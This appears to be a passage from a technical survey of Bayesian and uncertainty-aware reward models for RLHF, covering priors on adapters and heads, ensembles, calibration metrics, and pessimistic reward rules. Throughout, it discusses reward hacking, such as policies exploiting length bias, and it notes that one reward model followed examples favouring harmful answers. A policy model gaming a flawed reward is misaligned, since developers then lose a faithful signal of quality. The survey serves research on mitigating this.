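*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) extended the approach into the transformer by putting the prior on adapters, the small matrices that LoRA adds to the frozen weights. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, adapters of rank 16 have about 131,000 entries, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself. The method trains the adapters to the posterior mode and then fits a Gaussian around it.

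The reward is no longer linear in the uncertain weights, so its variance is approximately gᵀH⁻¹g, where g is the gradient of the reward with respect to the adapter weights. The gradient replaces h, as in the neural tangent kernel. The uncertainty now covers changes in how the model represents responses, but only small ones around a single trained solution.

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, choose the uncertain directions differently. They write the full set of weights as

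θ = θ* + A z,

where z has only 200 coordinates. A short run of ordinary training on a small initial dataset supplies the offset θ*, and the main directions in which the weights moved during that run supply the matrix A. Both then stay fixed, and z has a Gaussian prior centred on zero.

An extended Kalman filter updates this distribution after every comparison, without revisiting old ones. It shifts the mean of z in proportion to the prediction error, with the largest shifts in directions that are still uncertain, and reduces the variance in the direction the comparison tested.

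Zhou and Biyik tested the method on 12 simulated control tasks, with 60 comparisons per task and networks of two 64-unit layers. It predicted held-out preferences as well as or better than four other Bayesian methods. It trained about 5 times as fast as an ensemble of five networks and over 40 times as fast as sampling the last layer's weights. On the one task where they measured calibration, it had the lowest error. However, policies trained on the learnt rewards performed about the same whichever method was used to learn the rewards. Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether the approach will work for reward models the size of language models.

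Fixing θ* and A is a strong assumption because it gives zero prior probability to any reward function that requires moving the weights outside the 200 chosen directions. The filter cannot reach such a function, however many comparisons it later receives.

### A sparse, non-negative prior

A Gaussian prior makes many small weights more plausible than a few large ones. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, make the opposite assumption, that only a few factors matter for any response. Their reward is

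r = θ·Φ,

where θ measures how strongly each factor is present in the response and Φ gives each factor's weight. All the entries are zero or positive, and both θ and Φ have Gamma priors, which can concentrate most of their probability near zero.

For each response, the language model outputs the parameters of a distribution over θ. Training maximises the likelihood of the comparisons minus a penalty for moving the distributions of θ and Φ away from their priors. The language model's weights have no prior but continue to train, so this method, unlike a Bayesian linear head, regularises the representation as well as the final layer.

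With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 40,000 comparisons, the reward model with the explicit prior was 74.2% accurate on held-out comparisons, compared with 68.8% for an ordinary reward model and 69.9% for an ensemble. The RewardBench score rose by 8.0 points, from 64.5 to 72.5. With 400,000 comparisons, it rose by 5.0 points. When Duan and colleagues started from an 8-billion-parameter model that was already a strong reward model, the score rose by only 0.5 points, from 93.1 to 93.6. These results fit the expectation that a prior matters less as data accumulate.

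The method also reduced the correlation between length and reward from 0.49 to 0.12 on test pairs where the rejected response is deliberately longer and better formatted.

Sparsity alone doesn't explain this result. In the two-feature example, suppose the weights have an exponential prior, a special case of the Gamma distribution, and the margin on the training pair is 2.5. The most probable weights are then (0, 1.25), which put all the weight on length, whereas a Gaussian prior gives (0.5, 1). The sparse prior favours length because the base model encodes it at a larger scale, so a smaller total weight is enough to produce the margin. In the real model the features change during training, which may be how it avoids this outcome. Duan and colleagues also report that the method beat a strong baseline even at extreme penalty strengths, so some of the benefit may come from the factor layer rather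 than the prior.

Two experts compared answers from a policy trained against this reward model with the original model's answers on 50 prompts. They preferred the trained policy's answers 51% of the time and the original model's 31% of the time. The test didn't include a policy trained against an ordinary reward model, so it doesn't isolate the prior's contribution.

### A prior on the preference itself

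*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) puts the prior on the probability that people prefer one response to another, not on the model's weights. The model reads example comparisons in its prompt, followed by the response to be scored, and outputs a utility and a confidence. For a pair of responses, the difference in utility sets the mean of a Beta distribution over the preference probability, and the two confidences set how narrow it is. After training, the weights stay fixed, and only the examples in the prompt change the model's predictions.

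The training loss rewards a high probability for the labeller's choice and penalises distance from a uniform prior, with a strength of λ/N when the prompt contains N examples. For a single choice, the best attainable distribution has mean

(1 + N/λ) / (2 + N/λ).

This is the mean that Bayes' rule gives after the chosen response has won all N/λ votes. With λ = 0.1, one example in the prompt counts as ten votes and the mean is 92%. With 16 examples, the mean is 99.4%. By choosing λ, the designer therefore sets how much evidence each example supplies, whether or not the example is relevant to the pair.

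The method made the model much easier to steer. Accuracy on the benchmark RM-Bench rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64, while an ordinary Bradley-Terry model scored 70.2%. Hong and colleagues also reversed the preferences in a fraction of the examples and checked whether the model reversed the same fraction of its predictions. With 32 examples, the average gap between the two fractions was 0.26 for a Bradley-Terry model trained on prompts with examples, 0.25 for their model without the penalty, and 0.10 for the full method, so the penalty pulling the model towards the prior accounted for most of the improvement. The model also followed examples that favoured harmful or dishonest answers, with up to 89% accuracy.

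The reward model's confidence is another output of the network, which was trained on familiar kinds of comparison. So for an unfamiliar response, an implicit prior determines the confidence as well as the reward.

### How the methods compare

*RewardUQ* tests four methods under the same conditions: a Bayesian linear head, an ensemble of 20 small two-layer heads on a frozen base model, an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters, and a log-probability reward model that randomly switches off parts of its last hidden layer. It trains them on three preference datasets and evaluates them on RewardBench.

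They measure calibration in two ways. One error is the average gap between predicted and actual preference rates, and the other is the average amount by which actual rates fall outside the predicted bounds. They also count a prediction as confident when the two responses' reward intervals don't overlap. Writing T and F for the numbers of right and wrong predictions, and CT and CF for the confident ones among them, their ranking score is

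CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T).

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 comparisons right and is confident about 40 of those and 5 of the 20 it gets wrong. Its score is 0.34. If its intervals had no width, every prediction would count as confident and the score would rise to 0.40. The ranking score alone can therefore reward a model for having no uncertainty. To limit this, the researchers first discarded settings with a calibration error above 0.05 or a bound error above 0.01 on validation data.

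The Bayesian head had the highest score in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of small heads after training on the UltraFeedback dataset. On RewardBench, calibration errors mostly stayed below 0.10 and bound errors below 0.04. Scores improved less and less as base models grew larger, which the researchers attribute to greater overconfidence.

The choice of base model mattered more than the choice of method. Some runs started from general Qwen 3 models, and others from versions that another group had already trained as reward models on about 26 million comparisons. The methods with a frozen base model gained most from this earlier training. They did worse than the two methods that adapt the network itself when the runs started from general Qwen 3 models.

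Those 26 million comparisons are 95 to 420 times as many as the Bayesian update used. Most of the information about preferences therefore came through the frozen representation, and the posterior over the head does not account for errors in that representation. *RewardUQ* also does not test any of the methods in policy training, so its results apply to ordinary responses, not to those from a policy optimised against the reward model.

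### Tying ensemble heads to their starting weights

*RewardUQ* keeps its ensemble heads different from one another by penalising each head's distance from its own random starting weights. For a linear head with a quadratic loss, we can compare the result with a true posterior. Suppose the starting weights have variance 1/λ and the comparisons provide information D about some direction. Each head ends at a weighted average of its starting value and the value that best fits the data, with weights λ and D. The variance across heads is then λ/(λ + D)², while the posterior variance is 1/(λ + D).

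Where there are no data, the ensemble reproduces the prior exactly. With D = λ, it has half the correct variance, and with D = 9λ, a tenth. The heads become too similar because they all fit the same labels, including the same noise in those labels. In *RewardUQ*, the ensemble matches the correct variance even less closely, because the heads are nonlinear and their initial variance is not tied to the penalty. Its hyperparameter search set the penalty to zero for the two smallest Qwen 3 models.

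### What a policy should do with an uncertain reward

Once a reward has a distribution p instead of a single value, policy training needs a rule for turning the distribution into a number. Hahami and colleagues derive a cautious rule by imagining an adversary who replaces p with a less favourable distribution Q. The adversary wants to make the average reward low but pays for departing from p, and so minimises

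E_Q[r] + β × KL(Q ‖ p).

The solution has the same form as the optimal policy in RLHF, with the sign of the reward reversed:

Q*(r) = p(r) × exp(−r/β) / C, with C = E_p[exp(−r/β)].

Substituting Q* into the adversary's objective turns it into β × KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β log C. The first term is zero when Q equals Q*, and what remains is the pessimistic effective reward:

−β log E[exp(−r/β)].

This formula includes the three rules that Coste and colleagues had tested on ensembles. When β is very large, the adversary can change almost nothing, so the result is close to the mean. As β approaches zero, the adversary moves all the probability to the worst case, so the result approaches the minimum. If p is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², the formula is exactly μ − σ²/(2β), the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

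Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response at 3 and two score it at −1. The mean is 2.2 and the variance is 2.56.

| β | Pessimistic effective reward | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.06 | 2.07 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −10.6 |

At β = 0.1, the Gaussian formula gives a reward far below the lowest score from any model in the ensemble. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it as a default, because small ensembles give poor estimates of anything beyond the mean and variance. A Bayesian linear head has a Gaussian posterior by construction, so the formula is exact there.

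The paper uses the same β for the adversary and for the KL penalty on the policy, so the size of the deduction needs no separate tuning. It acknowledges that these are separate choices. The β in the KL penalty sets how far the policy may move, while the adversary's β sets how much the developer distrusts the reward distribution.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) applies uncertainty at a different point, when determining whether a response's reward is above average. Many training algorithms sample several responses to a prompt and make those with above-average rewards more likely. If the reward model puts a response on the wrong side of the average, training pushes the policy in the wrong direction. With a Gaussian prior and a Laplace approximation for the head, the difference between a response's reward and the average is also Gaussian, so the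 probability of such a mistake is easy to calculate. The paper's main method instead considers the worst case and computes how far the head's weights would have to move to change the sign of that difference.

### Why the Bayesian reading raises uncertain rewards

Hahami and colleagues also derive a rule from Bayes' rule alone, and it favours uncertain responses. Following Korbak and colleagues, they treat the reference model as a prior over responses and update it on the event that a response is "optimal". The probability of this event is exp(r/β), with rewards shifted so that the highest is zero. When r is uncertain, the probability of being optimal is the average of exp(r/β), and the effective reward becomes

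β log E[exp(r/β)].

This quantity is never below the mean, and for a Gaussian it equals μ + σ²/(2β). The exponential grows faster as r rises, so a chance that a response is excellent raises the quantity more than an equal chance that it is terrible lowers it. A response that could be either is therefore more likely to be "optimal" than one that is certainly average.

The choice of rule matters most when β is small. In the Gaussian process example, the rewards of responses A and B have means of 0.56 and −0.56, each with a standard deviation of 0.83, while C, which nobody has compared, has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose the reference model gives all three the same probability and β is 0.1. A policy trained on the mean rewards writes C 0.4% of the time. If we treat the reward distributions as Gaussian, the pessimistic rule leads to a policy that practically never writes C, and the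 optimistic rule leads to one that almost always does.

Neither rule follows from maximising expected reward. The RLHF objective is linear in the reward, so averaging it over a posterior gives the same result as using the posterior mean reward, as Ramachandran and Amir found for inverse reinforcement learning. If the posterior were correct, a developer who cared only about the average outcome would have no reason to penalise uncertainty. Pessimism is reasonable for developers who give bad outcomes more weight than good ones, or who doubt the posterior.

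### When the posterior is narrow and wrong

Such doubt is reasonable when only the head has an explicit prior. That prior is the same for every weight, but the base model determines how each weight affects the reward. The representation's implicit prior therefore remains.

Suppose labellers who care only about quality make 1,000 comparisons with the difference (1, 2) and choose the better, longer answer 90% of the time. The short good answer should then score 2.2 points more than the long poor one. The table shows a Bayesian head's predictions for that pair.

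| Prior standard deviation of each weight | Mean difference in reward | Standard deviation | Probability that the short good answer has the higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.3 | 1.79 | 23% |
| 0.1 | −1.1 | 0.19 | almost 0 |

With the narrow prior, the true value lies about 18 standard deviations from the posterior mean, so subtracting a penalty for uncertainty would barely change the result. The wider prior gives a more realistic spread, but the posterior mean still favours length because the base model encodes length at twice the scale of quality.

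An explicit prior at least lets a developer correct this. Reducing the prior standard deviation of the length weight from 1 to 0.5 cancels the difference in scale, and the mean difference becomes zero. Reducing it to 0.1 expresses the belief that length hardly matters, and the mean becomes +2.0, close to the truth. However, the head of a real reward model has thousands of weights, none labelled "length", so someone would first have to find the direction that represents length.

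A worse failure occurs when the representation omits information relevant to the reward. If the base model gives the same vector to a correct proof and to one with a subtle mistake, then h − h′ is zero, and so are the mean and variance of the difference in reward. The Bayesian head then assigns probability 1 to the two proofs having equal reward, whatever the prior on its weights.

Methods that penalise uncertainty depend on this being rare. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) explicitly assumes that the expected error of the reward is at most some increasing function of the measured uncertainty. Its method reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% in small grid worlds and simulated robot tasks. The assumption may well hold in those settings, but the proofs violate it because they have nonzero error despite zero uncertainty.

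### Measuring distance from the data

One reply to the objection is that a good method should become less certain as responses move away from the training data. A Bayesian head does this to some extent, but, as with the ensemble of linear heads, a mistaken reward grows with distance as fast as the standard deviation does. Under the pessimistic Gaussian rule, the deduction grows with the square of the distance, so it eventually outweighs the mistaken reward. With the narrow prior above and β = 1, that happens only when the two answers are about 64 times as far apart as in the example.

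Other methods measure unfamiliarity separately from the reward. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty for atypical responses when choosing the best of N candidates. It trains the penalty only on school maths problems and also tests it on harder maths and a general reasoning benchmark. Such a penalty can lower the score of a strange response even if every reward model rates it highly. But it doesn't distinguish unusually bad responses from unusually good ones, so it also discourages improvements that the labellers never saw.

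Reward models in an ensemble don't always disagree more about responses that are further from their training data. *Pessimism's Paradox* measured the angle between the hidden representation of each response and the average representation in the reward model's training data. Policies trained with DPO at higher values of β produced responses that were closer to this average, yet the ensemble disagreed more about them. A single average is a crude summary of a varied dataset, so a response can be close to it even if labellers never compared anything similar.

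Distances of this kind also come from a network's representation, so two responses that the network fails to distinguish are at distance zero. To address this, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also calculates how large an error in the representation would change the sign of a response's advantage over the average. This allows for errors in h, but the developer has to guess their size, and the calculation treats errors in every direction as equally likely to matter.

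### Fresh comparisons on optimised responses

New comparisons can correct a mistaken posterior if they test the mistake. In the example with 1,000 comparisons, suppose labellers then compare the short good answer with the long poor one. With the wider prior, a single choice of the short good answer moves the most probable difference in reward from −1.3 to +0.2. With the narrow prior, it takes about 80 comparisons, 72 of them in favour of the short good answer, to bring the difference to zero. An overconfident prior therefore produces wrong scores and increases the number of labels needed to correct them.

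It may still help developers choose what to label. Even with the narrow prior, the standard deviation is 0.19 for the unfamiliar pair, compared with 0.09 for the familiar one. Choosing comparisons only requires ranking the uncertainties correctly, although penalising rewards requires their sizes to be right. This doesn't help with the two proofs, because they would come last in any list ordered by uncertainty.

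*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* tests the combination of a Bayesian last layer and fresh comparisons on a language model with 70 million parameters. In each round, the policy writes several responses. The algorithm draws a reward function from the posterior, picks the response that function scores highest, and then picks a rival. A setting α determines whether the rival is a strong response (α = 1) or one for which the outcome of the comparison is very uncertain (α = 0). Another reward model labels the comparisons in place of a human.

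With 1,400 comparisons, the reward model's accuracy averaged 59.7% over three runs at α = 0.5, compared with 56.1% when the algorithm chose both responses at random. All five values of α beat random choice. In a single run with 3,500 comparisons, accuracy was 54.9% for random choice, 58.7% at α = 0, which favors uncertain rivals, and 63.5% at α = 1, which favors strong ones. Even at α = 1, the algorithm used the posterior to pick the first response, but no run replaced the posterior with a point estimate, so the improvement may come mostly from asking about responses that score highly.
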